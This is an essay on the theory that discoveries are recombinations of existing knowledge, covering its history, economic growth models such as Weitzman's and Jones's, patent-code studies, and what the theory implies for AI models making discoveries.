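# Discovery as recombination: the evidence from innovation studies and what it implies for AI models

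## What it means to say that a discovery is a recombination

In the study of innovation, recombination means making something new out of things people already know. Many economists, sociologists and historians of technology think most inventions come about this way, and perhaps most scientific discoveries too. *Inventing modern invention* (2024), a working paper from Harvard's Growth Lab, calls this the canonical view among economists who follow Joseph Schumpeter.

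Recently, people have also applied this view to AI. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from an enormous body of human writing. If discoveries are mostly new arrangements of old knowledge, a system that holds most of that knowledge might be able to make most of the discoveries. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what counts as old knowledge.

### Where the idea comes from

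According to the economist W. Brian Arthur's *The structure of invention* (2007), the engineer Robert Thurston had the idea of recombination by 1889 and Schumpeter by 1911, though neither built a theory of invention on it. Schumpeter used the phrase "new combinations" to cover more than inventions. He wrote in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911, in English 1934) that producing anything means combining materials and forces within our reach, and that producing something else means combining them differently. He listed five kinds of new combination: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new way of organising an industry. Even a new method of production did not have to rest on a scientific discovery. He excluded change that happens gradually in small steps, because adding more mail coaches, for example, never produces a railway.

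Schumpeter supplied the vocabulary more than the evidence. His term "new combination" also covers changes that involve no invention, such as a firm entering a new market.

The claim that inventions themselves are recombinations took shape in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, among writers who, according to Arthur, were reacting against the belief that radical novelty is the work of great men. The sociologist William Fielding Ogburn treated mental ability as nearly constant and, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, thought the stock of earlier inventions, which he called the culture base, mattered more. He thought this stock grew roughly geometrically, as Allport (1924) reported in *Social Change: An Analysis of Professor Ogburn's Culture Theory*, and he supported his case with a long list of inventions that two or more people had made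 independently at about the same time. The list is good evidence that the ingredients were available, but weaker evidence that all the ingredients were old, because two people can also come across the same new phenomenon in the same year.

Ogburn also pushed S. C. Gilfillan, whose *The Sociology of Invention* came out in 1935, to test the theory on a case. According to Ballandonne, this led to a companion book on the history of the ship.

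The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher, who wanted to know how inventors think, defined invention as the "constructive assimilation of preexisting elements" into new patterns. Martin Weitzman later built the idea into a model of economic growth, and Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, quote the definition from him. Usher had in mind experiments in which chimpanzees used a nearby stick to get fruit that was out of reach. He described four steps: someone perceives a problem, circumstances bring together everything a solution needs, an act of insight joins the pieces, and a long period of critical revision follows. Arthur objects that this account leaves the crucial step, getting the right pieces in front of the right person, largely to luck.

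Arthur defines a technology as a means to a human purpose. Its parts each have a purpose too, so they are themselves technologies. A jet engine has a compressor, the compressor has a system to bleed off pressure surges, and this nesting can be five or six layers deep. An inventor facing a new problem works back and forth between these layers until every sub-problem can be solved with something already available or something that can be built from it. "To invent something is to find it in what previously exists", he concludes, though he adds that every technology also relies on some natural effect that somebody first had to notice.

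### Four terms and a light bulb

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014), a study of US patents, lists what goes into an incandescent light bulb: electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. Each is a *component*, meaning a part, material, method or idea that people knew before the discovery and that the discoverer used.

A *recombination* is a discovery that is new only in how it combines known components. Edison's light bulb is the standard example. *The Economist* pointed out that none of the bulb's parts was new in the 1870s (article reposted on the blog nprtheeconomistworld).

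An *origination* introduces a component that nobody had before. Whoever first made a thin conductor glow by running a current through it originated a component that Edison later used. *The Economist* contrasted the light bulb with the transistor because the transistor involved a lot of new physics. Van der Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky (2011) had earlier distinguished origination from recombination, observing that some technologies appear with few antecedents and start a path of their own.

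A *refinement* improves on something while reusing a combination already on record. For example, a bulb that has the same parts as earlier bulbs but lasts longer is a refinement.

These terms do not rank discoveries by importance. Arthur classes Watt's steam engine as an improvement on Newcomen's because it worked on the same principle, and he uses it to show that an improvement can matter more economically than a pure invention.

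### The problem of grain

The two lists of bulb parts differ in that Youn and colleagues include an inert gas where *The Economist* has a vacuum. Both are right about some bulbs, since the early ones held a vacuum and gas came later. The first gas-filled bulb was a new combination if the component is "inert gas", but a refinement if the component is "an interior without oxygen", because the old bulb then had the same parts. Nothing about the bulb settles which it was. The answer depends on how finely one specifies the components, and this is the problem of grain.

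Anything counts as a recombination if its parts are defined finely enough, since every drug consists of familiar atoms and every scientific paper of familiar letters. The thesis that discovery is recombination is then true but useless, because no possible discovery could count against it. It would also imply far too much about what machines can discover. A monkey at a typewriter recombines letters and could in principle produce any paper ever written, but Felin and Singell calculate that its chance of typing just the word "technology" on a fifty-key machine is about one in 98 quadrillion.

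One can also rig the answer by describing the parts so specifically that almost nothing counts as a recombination. Probably nobody before Edison had a filament of exactly the same material, thickness and resistance, so under that description the bulb is an origination. Arthur's view that parts contain further parts doesn't give a natural level at which to stop, either. Frank Whittle's jet engine was a new kind of engine, but its central component, the turbine, was an old device that he put to a new purpose.

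The thesis that discoveries are recombinations is informative only when somebody fixes the level of the components, preferably before looking at the discoveries. Youn and colleagues write that without countable units, talk of technological combination is "more a metaphor than a model". They use the labels that patent examiners attach to inventions as their units.

The claim that all of a discovery's components were already known needs a date as well as a level of description. A glowing filament was a known component in 1879 but not in 1779. Once something new has been invented, later inventors can use it as a component. The transistor, for example, was new in the late 1940s and has been a standard part of electronics ever since.

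Felin and Singell's deeper objection is that nobody can list the components in advance. Technology has no counterpart to the 26 letters of the alphabet. Someone counting the things in a room would have to decide whether to include the crack in the table or the distance to the window. Their best example is the pitfall trap. Everybody knew about the ground, but only as something to walk on, until hunters thought of digging a hole in it to catch large animals. Felin and Singell argue that a person needs a theory of the problem before they can see the ground as a possible component.

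This is a strong objection to listing components in hindsight, because once a trap exists it is easy to see which of the countless available things went into it. The objection is weaker when the components are counted from a list drawn up beforehand. Such a count may miss some components, but nobody chose the listed ones to fit the discovery.

### From recombination to AI

The argument about AI has three premises.

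1. Most valuable discoveries recombine known components.
2. A trained model can produce such combinations.
3. Somebody, or some procedure, can pick the good ones out from the rest.

If all three hold, models trained on what is already known can reach most valuable discoveries. "Known" here has to mean recorded in the papers, patents and data available at a given date, on which someone could train a model. This record contains less than people know. *The Latent Shape of Discovery* (Dsouza, 2026) points out that papers leave out most failed experiments and much laboratory craft. A component can therefore be familiar to every technician in a field and still be missing from the record.

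What a model can produce depends on its training distribution, the pattern of examples it learned from, including which things occur together and how often. In writing about lamps, for example, filaments often appear with glass but hardly ever with mustard seeds. A combination is new if it is missing from the examples, even if each component is common. It is uncertain whether a model can produce combinations that seem unlikely given its examples.

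Few people set the argument out in full, but several come close. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke responds to sceptics who think that a program trained to predict the next word can only reshuffle what it has seen. He replies that people also get their ideas by recombining old ones, so they too are limited by their training data. That is a fair answer to the claim that models can't have new ideas in principle, but it falls well short of the argument's conclusion, because people's "training data" includes whatever they come across in the world. Goedecke himself notes that the original Eureka moment came from an accidental experiment in a bathtub. Sivers's notes on Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* give a looser version of the argument, in which language models are "connection machines" and a little randomness makes them a tool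 for innovation.

*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern, turns the argument into a procedure. A program draws two concepts at random from a store, a model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and a critic model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Links that pass go back into the store, where later draws can pair them with other concepts, so Gwern thinks drawing two at a time is enough. The procedure would miss three ideas that are interesting together but dull in every pairing, though Gwern suspects such cases are too rare to matter. Because almost every draw is worthless, the procedure might cost twenty times as much as ordinary use. It also depends on ideas being easier to judge than to come up with.

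Both writers were responding to a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025). Patel asked why AI models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would have spotted at least one cure. In effect, he was inferring from the lack of discoveries that something in the argument's premises must be wrong. By 2026, Tom Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* could cite AI systems with verified solutions to open research questions in mathematics.

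Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, nonetheless rejects the argument. He distinguishes deduction, which draws consequences from premises, and induction, which finds patterns in data, from abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models can do the first two, or nearly, but that their structure rules out the third. His test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein started work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted the observations almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and it could not have deduced the theory's premises, because deduction has to start from premises. Zahavy grants that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly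 derive the rest.

Whether general relativity was a recombination depends on what counts as a component. Experimenters had already shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The mathematics of curvature also existed, and Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help with it. The theory looks largely like a recombination if the components are measured facts and mathematical tools. But if they are physical principles, the theory included a new one, the idea that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable. Zahavy and an opponent could therefore agree on every detail of the history and still disagree about whether the theory was a recombination.

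In *Human knowledge will still be needed*, the economist Tatyana Deryugina argues that even the best possible model, trained on everything humanity knew around 1875, would be extremely unlikely to have invented everything since. Nobody had yet discovered the electron or radioactivity, and many doctors still blamed disease on bad air, so the training data would have included errors stated as fact as well as gaps. Such a model might have proposed better steam engines and telegraph networks. Deryugina considers discovering phenomena that no one yet understands a different activity from recombining ideas.

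Some of her examples are stronger than others. It is hard to see how any amount of rereading would have turned up the electron, but relativity is less clear. She says that nothing in the textbooks of 1875 suggested that time could slow down. Zahavy thinks an AI could plausibly have noticed that Maxwell's equations, which physicists already had, clash with Newton's absolute time. An AI that noticed the clash would still have had to resolve it.

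In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton, a computer scientist, says that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, and that a generative model alone supplies only the variation. If nothing recognises the value of a new idea, the idea is lost. Felin and Singell's count supports his emphasis on selection, since fifty components already allow more than a quadrillion combinations. Sutton exempts systems that include a test, such as a program whose proofs a checker can verify, but it is an open question how far this exemption extends beyond mathematics, code and games.

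In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Andy Masley describes asking the AI model Claude how many avocado toasts would pay for renovating Union Station in Washington. The answer, roughly half a billion, was a justified true belief that he thinks nobody had held before, so he concludes that new knowledge is easy to produce. But he finds it hard to imagine a model inventing a new concept, such as negative numbers, if its training data contained no hint of it. In effect, he accepts that models can recombine existing ideas but doubts that they can originate new concepts. If he is right, how much models can discover depends largely on how much of discovery is recombination.

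The premise about discoveries and the premise about models must also refer to recombination at the same level of description. Dsouza observes that newness is easy to achieve in a text, more interesting in a plausible hypothesis and much harder to achieve in a verified causal mechanism. Models plainly recombine words, whereas patent studies look for recombination among technologies. An argument that supports the premise about models with words and the premise about discoveries with technologies uses "recombination" in two different senses.

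Finally, "most valuable discoveries" can mean either the majority of the discoveries that have some value or the few that have the most. Suppose that, of 100 discoveries, 95 are recombinations worth 1 unit each and five are originations worth 100 units each. Recombination then accounts for 95 per cent of the valuable discoveries but none of the five most valuable, which hold 84 per cent of the total value. The two readings can differ like this whenever value has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. Counting patents or papers gives evidence about the majority of valuable discoveries but may give very little about the most valuable ones.

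Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction*, suspect that science is split along these lines. They think that research at the frontier grows largely by adding combinations, such as satellites with radio navigation in GPS, while the small core of basic theory changes when one idea displaces another, as relativity displaced Newton's dynamics. They expect the large memory of AI systems to help with combining ideas, but not necessarily with displacing them. If they are right, a model could make most valuable discoveries by combining ideas but miss many of the most valuable ones, which displace existing theories.

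## Economic models of growth by recombination

Several economists have modeled how fast progress would be if new ideas came from combining old ones. These models assume that discovery is recombination, so they can't be evidence for it. But each model has to include some limit that keeps the enormous number of possible combinations from producing explosive growth, and how much a machine that combines ideas could add depends on what that limit is.

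### Pairs of ideas and the cost of testing them

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed new ones. In the simplest version of the model, ideas combine two at a time, so n ideas make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Most pairs are useless, but those that work join the stock of ideas and can pair with everything else in the next round. Once the light bulb existed, for example, inventors could use it in headlights. Privileggi (2010) sets out the equations in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, in which each round adds only the pairs that were not available the round before.

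*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay by the economist Matt Clancy, works through an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 per cent of new pairs succeed. Rounding down throughout, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
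| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Growth looks ordinary for the first few rounds, but round 7 produces 87 times as many ideas as existed when it began. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas, so a constant success rate eventually leads to explosive growth.

But each pair has to be tested, and Clancy supposes that a test costs $1 million. American output in 2020 was about $21 trillion, enough to pay for about 21 million tests. Round 6 would take less than a tenth of that output, but round 7 would cost about seven times as much as the country produced. From then on, the budget for tests limits how many new ideas are found each year. An economy that can afford a million tests a year finds 10,000 new ideas a year, whether it has 153 million untested pairs or 153 billion.

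In Weitzman's own version, a pair's chance of success depends on the money spent on it, rather than each test having a fixed price. Spending x on a pair gives it a chance of success π(x), which rises with x but with diminishing returns. If a research budget of J is split equally among H new pairs, each gets J/H, and the expected number of successes is H × π(J/H). Suppose that π(x) = x/(1 + x) and the budget is 100. Ten pairs then yield about 9 successes, a hundred yield 50, a thousand yield 91 and a million yield just under 100. Adding still more pairs would yield almost no more successes, because this budget limits the total to 100, but doubling the budget would double that limit.

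The same thing happens for any curve of this general shape. As H grows, the number of successes approaches J × π′(0), which does not depend on H. Here π′(0) is the chance of success per dollar for the first small amount spent on a pair. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on research, and new ideas raise output, the budget and the stock of ideas end up growing at the same constant percentage rate. From this, Weitzman draws his main conclusion that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not by the supply of potential ideas.

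Even steady growth isn't guaranteed. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) models a society that chooses how much to spend on research, rather than one that spends a fixed share. Its economy keeps growing only if the long-run return on capital exceeds the rate at which people discount the future and the society starts with enough capital. Otherwise, it eventually stops doing research, even though it still has plenty of pairs of ideas to try.

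Weitzman's result also depends on π′(0) staying the same however large the stock of ideas becomes, which Clancy points out isn't guaranteed. Ideas built from many earlier ideas might be harder to combine, in which case growth could stop. Or later inventions, perhaps including AI, might make good combinations easier to find, in which case growth could in principle become infinite. Weitzman showed what follows in each case, but we can't use his model to determine which case we are in.

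### Recipes, and the best of a great many draws

In Weitzman's model, an idea either works or it doesn't. But the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle, rather than because it gave people a second source of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) therefore gives each combination a productivity and assumes that the economy uses only the best one for each purpose.

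He also drops the restriction to pairs. A recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. Three ingredients give eight recipes, counting the empty one, and 266 give roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. When the economist Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like "chicken ice cream".

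If the productivity of each recipe is an independent draw from an exponential distribution, the chance that it exceeds x is e^(−θx), where θ is a constant. When θ is 1, about 37 per cent of recipes exceed a productivity of 1, 14 per cent exceed 2 and 5 per cent exceed 3, with the share falling by the same factor each time x rises by 1.

Of K recipes, on average K × e^(−θx) have quality above x. The quality of the best one should be near the level that only one recipe is expected to exceed. Setting K × e^(−θx) = 1 gives that level as x = (ln K)/θ. Jones proves a more exact version, in which the quality of the best recipe also has a random part that becomes negligible relative to ln K as K grows.

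With K = 2^N recipes, the best one has a productivity of about ln(2^N)/θ, or 0.69 × N/θ, which is proportional to the number of ingredients. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes but adds only a fixed amount to the best recipe's productivity. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million but only doubles the productivity of the best one.

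This makes the huge number of combinations much less impressive. If people have evaluated every recipe possible with 900 ingredients and a machine then does the same for 1,000, the machine evaluates about 10^30 times as many recipes, but its best one is 11 per cent better.

If N stops growing, so does K, and the best recipe stops improving. If N grows by a constant number each year, progress continues but its percentage rate falls. Ten new ingredients a year means 1 per cent growth when there are 1,000 ingredients and 0.5 per cent when there are 2,000. Only steady percentage growth in N gives steady percentage growth in productivity.

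In Jones's full model, researchers produce this growth in N, and income per person grows in the long run at the rate λn/(β(1 − φ)). Here n is population growth, λ is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work, φ is higher the more past work helps with new work, and β is higher the faster recipes become rare as their quality rises. Without population growth, the long-run growth rate is zero.

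N is the number of ingredients whose recipes people have evaluated, so it can stop growing because there are no new ingredients or because nobody has evaluated their recipes. Jones lets new ideas serve as ingredients for later ones, and he uses this to explain why nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor. But he doesn't separate ingredients that began as recombinations from those that began as originations. The argument about AI depends on this distinction, because a machine that could make all its ingredients from old ones could keep N growing, while one that needed new phenomena would have to wait for somebody to find them.

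In 1997, Samuel Kortum modelled progress as the best of a growing number of draws, without combinations. As Jones explains, the number of draws in Kortum's model grows by a steady percentage, and the draws come from a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail. The chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β), so the best of K draws grows like K^(1/β). If β is 2, making four times as many draws doubles the best result, however good it already is. Kortum found that steady growth needed this kind of tail. Jones showed that a much thinner tail is enough if the number of draws grows combinatorially.

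The results are very sensitive to the tail of the distribution. The table uses Jones's formulas. "Fades" means that the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, has a very thin tail.

| Distribution of productivity | Best of K draws grows like | If K grows by a steady percentage | If K = 2^N and N grows by a steady percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
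| Pareto | K^(1/β) | Steady growth | Explosive growth |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln K) | Fades | Accelerating growth |
| Exponential | ln K | Fades | Steady growth |
| Normal | √(ln K) | Fades | Steady growth, at half the rate of N |
| Gompertz | ln(ln K) | Fades | Fades |

With a Pareto tail and β equal to 2, the machine that went from 900 ingredients to 1,000 would find a recipe about a quadrillion times better than the old best, instead of 11 per cent better. The number of combinations is therefore a poor guide to the value of searching them unless we also know how quickly better recipes become rarer.

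Jones looks for evidence on this in patents. If patents are improvements on the best existing technology, Kortum's model implies a constant number each year, because each improvement is on average a fixed percentage gain. In Jones's model improvements are small, so steady growth needs more and more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. But by 2019 they received 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. The number of "breakthrough" patents, which other economists identified by their wording, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

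This favours Jones, but not decisively, because changes in patent law might explain part of the rise and breakthrough patents were roughly flat between 1950 and 1980. Even a perfect fit would only be evidence about the size and number of improvements, since each patent counts once whether its components are old or new.

Jones also assumes that each recipe's productivity is independent of the others. Real recipes that share most of their ingredients are probably similarly productive, as two bulbs with slightly different filaments are. He expects his results to hold if this similarity declines quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, but he doesn't prove it.

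### AI as a better guide to which combinations work

The most doubtful assumption in Jones's model is that people evaluate all 2^N recipes. He replies that they can discard most of the bad ones at a glance and spend research time only on the promising ones, much as chess grandmasters quickly find strong moves among a vast number of possible lines of play. Clancy notes that this conflicts with Weitzman's account. If evaluating each recipe takes even a little money, a research budget that grows exponentially can't keep up with a number of recipes that grows faster than exponentially, and progress slows down.

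*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) models this ability to discard bad combinations and introduces AI through it. A researcher with access to m ideas faces Z = 2^m combinations. The number of useful discoveries is proportional to (Z^s − 1)/s, where s, from 0 to 1, measures how well the researcher can search.

At s = 1, discoveries are proportional to the number of combinations. As s approaches 0, the formula becomes ln Z, which is proportional to m. For someone with access to 20 ideas, the formula gives about 14 at s = 0, about 2,000 at s = 0.5 and about a million at s = 1. Agrawal and colleagues liken the low end of this range to local search, in which an inventor starts from something that works and changes one component at a time.

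AI tools that find relevant papers raise m, the number of ideas a researcher can draw on, and tools that predict which combinations will work raise s. The Atomwise system, for example, predicts which molecules might make safe and effective drugs, so that chemists can test those first.

In this model, better access to ideas raises the long-run growth rate, but better prediction speeds up growth only temporarily. The effect of prediction is temporary because Agrawal and colleagues assume that s falls back towards zero as knowledge grows, since the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology. If s stays above zero by any fixed amount, growth eventually accelerates without limit.

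They chose the assumption partly to avoid that outcome, which they think would break any reasonable growth model. Search plausibly does get harder as knowledge accumulates. But the conclusion that better prediction affects growth only temporarily was built into the model, so it gives little reason for reassurance or disappointment.

Their later work gives more attention to testing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), AI ranks the candidates and researchers then test them. Better rankings make success more likely and searches shorter, but much of the gain may not appear without investment in testing capacity as well. This is Weitzman's limit again. If a laboratory can test 100 molecules a year, a better ranking changes which 100 it tests, and once the ranking is perfect, further gains require more testing capacity. *AI in Science* (2026), by the same three economists,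 treats AI as a tool that improves search over combinations rather than a complete replacement for scientists. They expect returns to differ between biology, which is rich in data, and physics, where there are few anomalies to learn from.

These models treat search as a technical problem. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds competition between firms. Each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines are. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but success brings a bigger advance and a more valuable temporary monopoly. AI helps with all combinations and proportionally more with distant ones, so one would expect firms to attempt more distant combinations.

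But AI also helps a firm's rivals. When everyone innovates faster, each monopoly lasts for less time, so a risky project that attempts a distant combination has less time to earn a profit. Under some conditions, firms therefore move towards distant combinations when a small share of research is automated, and back towards nearby ones when that share becomes large. Growth can still rise at that point because innovations arrive more often, although in some simulations it slows. The model assumes that distant combinations bring larger advances when they succeed, which Bazzichi and colleagues describe as a simplification rather than an empirical finding.

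### Novelties that open up further novelties

The adjacent possible is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for the things that are one step away from what already exists. When one of them comes into existence, it brings others within reach. For example, the invention of the light bulb brought headlights within reach.

Kauffman, Roger Koppl, Abigail Devereaux and James Herriot turned this into a model in 2019. As Clancy describes it, any pair of existing things has some chance of producing a new one, and larger sets have progressively smaller chances. Nobody in the model aims at anything or pays for research, yet the number of things grows slowly for a long time and then rises sharply. Koppl and his co-authors conclude that random tinkering made an industrial revolution inevitable somewhere, at some time, though they don't claim to explain why it happened in Britain in the eighteenth century.

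*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) uses the same theory to explain hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity's growth rate rises with its size. If doubling the quantity also doubles its growth rate, the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. The paper fits models of this kind to world population, economic output and technological innovation in the United States.

The fit is not strong evidence for recombination, because a curve that is flat for a long time and then steep can have many causes. For example, a larger population contains more inventors, whose inventions make it possible to feed a still larger population, so growth accelerates whether or not inventors combine existing ideas. A theory of accelerating growth also fits the last hundred years poorly, since income per person grew at a very steady rate.

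Francesca Tria and her co-authors published a model in 2014 that doesn't need a combinatorial explosion. It uses an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for something a person might come across, such as a word or a song. At each step somebody draws a ball, notes its colour, and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn.

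The relative sizes of ν and ρ determine how fast novelties appear. If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn grows roughly like the number of draws raised to the power ν/ρ. With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, four times as many draws produce only about twice as many colours. If ν is larger than ρ, novelties appear at a roughly constant rate. Tria and her co-authors compared the model with records such as the words in books and the songs people listened to online, where new items appear more and more slowly, as they do in the model when ν is smaller than ρ.

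But the colours in the urn never combine. Drawing a new colour adds other new colours, and the mathematics is the same whether these stand for recombinations that have just become possible or for phenomena that a new instrument has revealed. The model shows that novelties can lead to further novelties without recombination.

### Why breakthroughs have not multiplied with the possible pairs

In *Displacing Science*, Li, Lin and Wu (2024) object that the number of breakthroughs hasn't grown, though it should have grown greatly if existing ideas lead to new ones. They analysed about 41 million journal articles published between 1965 and 2020 using the disruption index, which scores a work from −1 to 1 by how far later papers cite it without citing the works it built on. The number of papers scoring above 0.3, roughly the top 1 per cent, stayed about the same over the period.

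Meanwhile, the number of papers published each year rose between five- and ninefold from 1970 to 2020, according to the databases Jones uses. If the number of ideas available to combine grew even fivefold, the number of possible pairs grew about twenty-five-fold.

In Weitzman's model, the number of possible pairs stops mattering once research capacity is the limit. This explains why breakthroughs haven't kept pace with pairs, but not why the number of breakthroughs is flat. As Agrawal and colleagues note, the number of research workers has grown exponentially, and in Weitzman's model a bigger research effort should produce proportionally more successes. They also cite figures showing that American productivity growth fell from 1.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 to 0.40 per cent between 2004 and 2014. To fit both facts, the research effort needed for each success would have to rise,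 which the basic version of the model rules out.

Jones's model does better. With an exponential tail, the average gap between the best recipe and the second best stays the same in absolute terms, so it shrinks as a percentage of what people already have. Steady growth then comes from more and more improvements, each proportionally smaller, and big leaps become rarer even though the number of possible recipes grows explosively. Taken literally, though, the model implies that leaps of any given percentage would eventually almost disappear. A constant number of breakthrough papers falls between that outcome and explosive growth in breakthroughs.

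Another explanation, from Agrawal and colleagues, is that each researcher can master a shrinking share of what is known while the number of possible combinations outgrows everyone's ability to search them. This would produce a slowdown, and of the explanations it is the one under which AI could help most. But they assume both effects in their model, so the slowdown can't confirm them.

The measured trend in discovery also depends on what one counts. The number of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over a century, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed flat for half a century. Some researchers attribute the apparent decline in disruptive science partly to flaws in the citation data. Li and colleagues think the decline is real and that the theory leaves out how new ideas displace old ones.

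None of this refutes the view that discoveries are recombinations, but the models are too easily adjusted to fit the objection. An economist can get explosive growth, steady growth or stagnation from the same combinatorial assumptions by changing how quickly good recipes become scarce or how much it costs to test one. Almost any growth record is therefore compatible with the view, so testing it requires looking at what went into individual inventions.

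## Counting recombinations in two centuries of US patents

The US Patent Office has sorted inventions into categories since around 1830. It has to check whether each application describes something new, and with about ten million patents on file, it can only do so if similar inventions are grouped together. Innovation researchers use these categories as a list of components that they didn't choose themselves.

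### How a patent gets its codes

A technology code consists of a class and a subclass. In the code 505/160, for example, 505 is the class for superconductor technology and 160 is the subclass for measuring or testing devices that use it above 30 kelvin. When Youn and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, the system had 474 classes and about 161,000 codes.

A patent's claims state what other people are legally barred from making or using without permission. Every patent must have one code for its most important claim and can have any number of others. Youn and colleagues write that examiners choose the codes, while Matte Hartog and his co-authors say in *Inventing modern invention* that outside contractors do. In either case, inventors can't make their work look more original by choosing an unusual mix of codes. If no existing code fits, the patent office can create one, and staff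 then add it to the older patents it describes.

The codes cover only what is new in an invention, so they don't list all its parts. A patent for a longer-lasting filament might have no code for the glass bulb around it. Patents also cover fairly small units, because the law limits each one to a single invention. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine" covered a method of controlling direction and altitude in flight, not the whole aeroplane.

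### New combinations and reused ones

Youn and colleagues explain their counting rule with five imaginary patents, using letters for the codes.

| Year | Patent | Codes | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | New |
| 1 | 2 | A, B | New |
| 2 | 3 | A, B | Reused |
| 2 | 4 | C, D, E | New |
| 2 | 5 | E | New |

A combination here is the exact set of codes on a patent, even if the set has only one code. The five patents contain five codes. They contain four different combinations, because only patent 3 repeats an earlier set.

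Of all US patents in the record, 77 per cent have at least two technology codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but this share has since fallen to about 12 per cent. About 60 of every 100 new patents introduced a new combination of codes, and the other 40 were refinements that reused a combination already on record.

The numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together until about 1870. After that, patents and combinations kept growing while the number of codes levelled off. About 150,000 of the 161,000 codes were already in use by the late nineteenth century. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

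Inventors are far from running out of combinations. With 161,000 codes there are about 13 billion possible pairs and 700 trillion possible sets of three, and inventors have used only a few million combinations of any size. They clearly don't choose at random, because 40 per cent of them use a set that somebody had used before, and random choice would hardly ever produce a repeat. Old components also stay in use, since 89 per cent of all codes appear on at least one patent applied for in 2000 or later.

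### How many of the new combinations are recombinations

The 60 per cent figure includes new combinations that are not recombinations. In the example with five patents, none of the four new combinations is a recombination. Patents 1, 2 and 4 each introduce a new code, which makes them originations, and patent 5 uses an existing code by itself. The Santa Fe Institute's *The language of invention* (2015), which compares codes to words and combinations to phrases, accordingly describes the 60 per cent as new words or new phrases.

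Originations can make up only a small share of patents, because each code can make its first appearance only once. That allows at most about 161,000 originations. *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact* (Kim, Cerigo and colleagues, 2015) counted 8.9 million utility patents, the ordinary kind for useful inventions, up to 2014, so originations are less than 2 per cent of the total. The same limit applies to cases like patent 5, because a code can appear alone for the first time only once. Subtracting both from the 60 per cent leaves at least 56 per cent of patents as recombinations. In the late nineteenth century only about 11,000 codes had yet to appear, so originations must have made up well under 1 per cent of patents since then.

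Strumsky and Lobo (2015), in *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, also compared combination with origination. In the working paper it was based on, Van der Leeuw and colleagues found that origination played a very limited role. But they found that reuse of existing technologies had risen steadily and recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new patents.

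This is hard to reconcile with a constant 60 per cent rate of new combinations, especially as overlapping teams used the same patent records. The teams probably distinguished recombination from refinement differently. Suppose codes A, B and C have appeared in every pair but never all together. A patent with all three has a new combination under the rule in the example, but one could reasonably say it only reuses familiar pairs.

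Origination stays rare wherever one draws that line. In 2013 the US Patent Office switched to the Cooperative Patent Classification, which follows different principles and aims for finer divisions. Strumsky and Lobo (2019), in *Sources of inventive novelty*, compared the two schemes and found that in both, refinements and combinations predominate and inventions with previously unseen technologies are very rare. So the result isn't peculiar to the old American scheme. It could still come from something the schemes share, since patent officials designed both to help people search for earlier inventions.

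Billington's *That's classified! Inventing a new patent taxonomy* used machine learning to build a new classification and found that statistical results about patents depended on which scheme was used. This is a reason for caution about counts of originations, but it doesn't contradict them, because the study tested how researchers should interpret regressions, not how many patents are originations.

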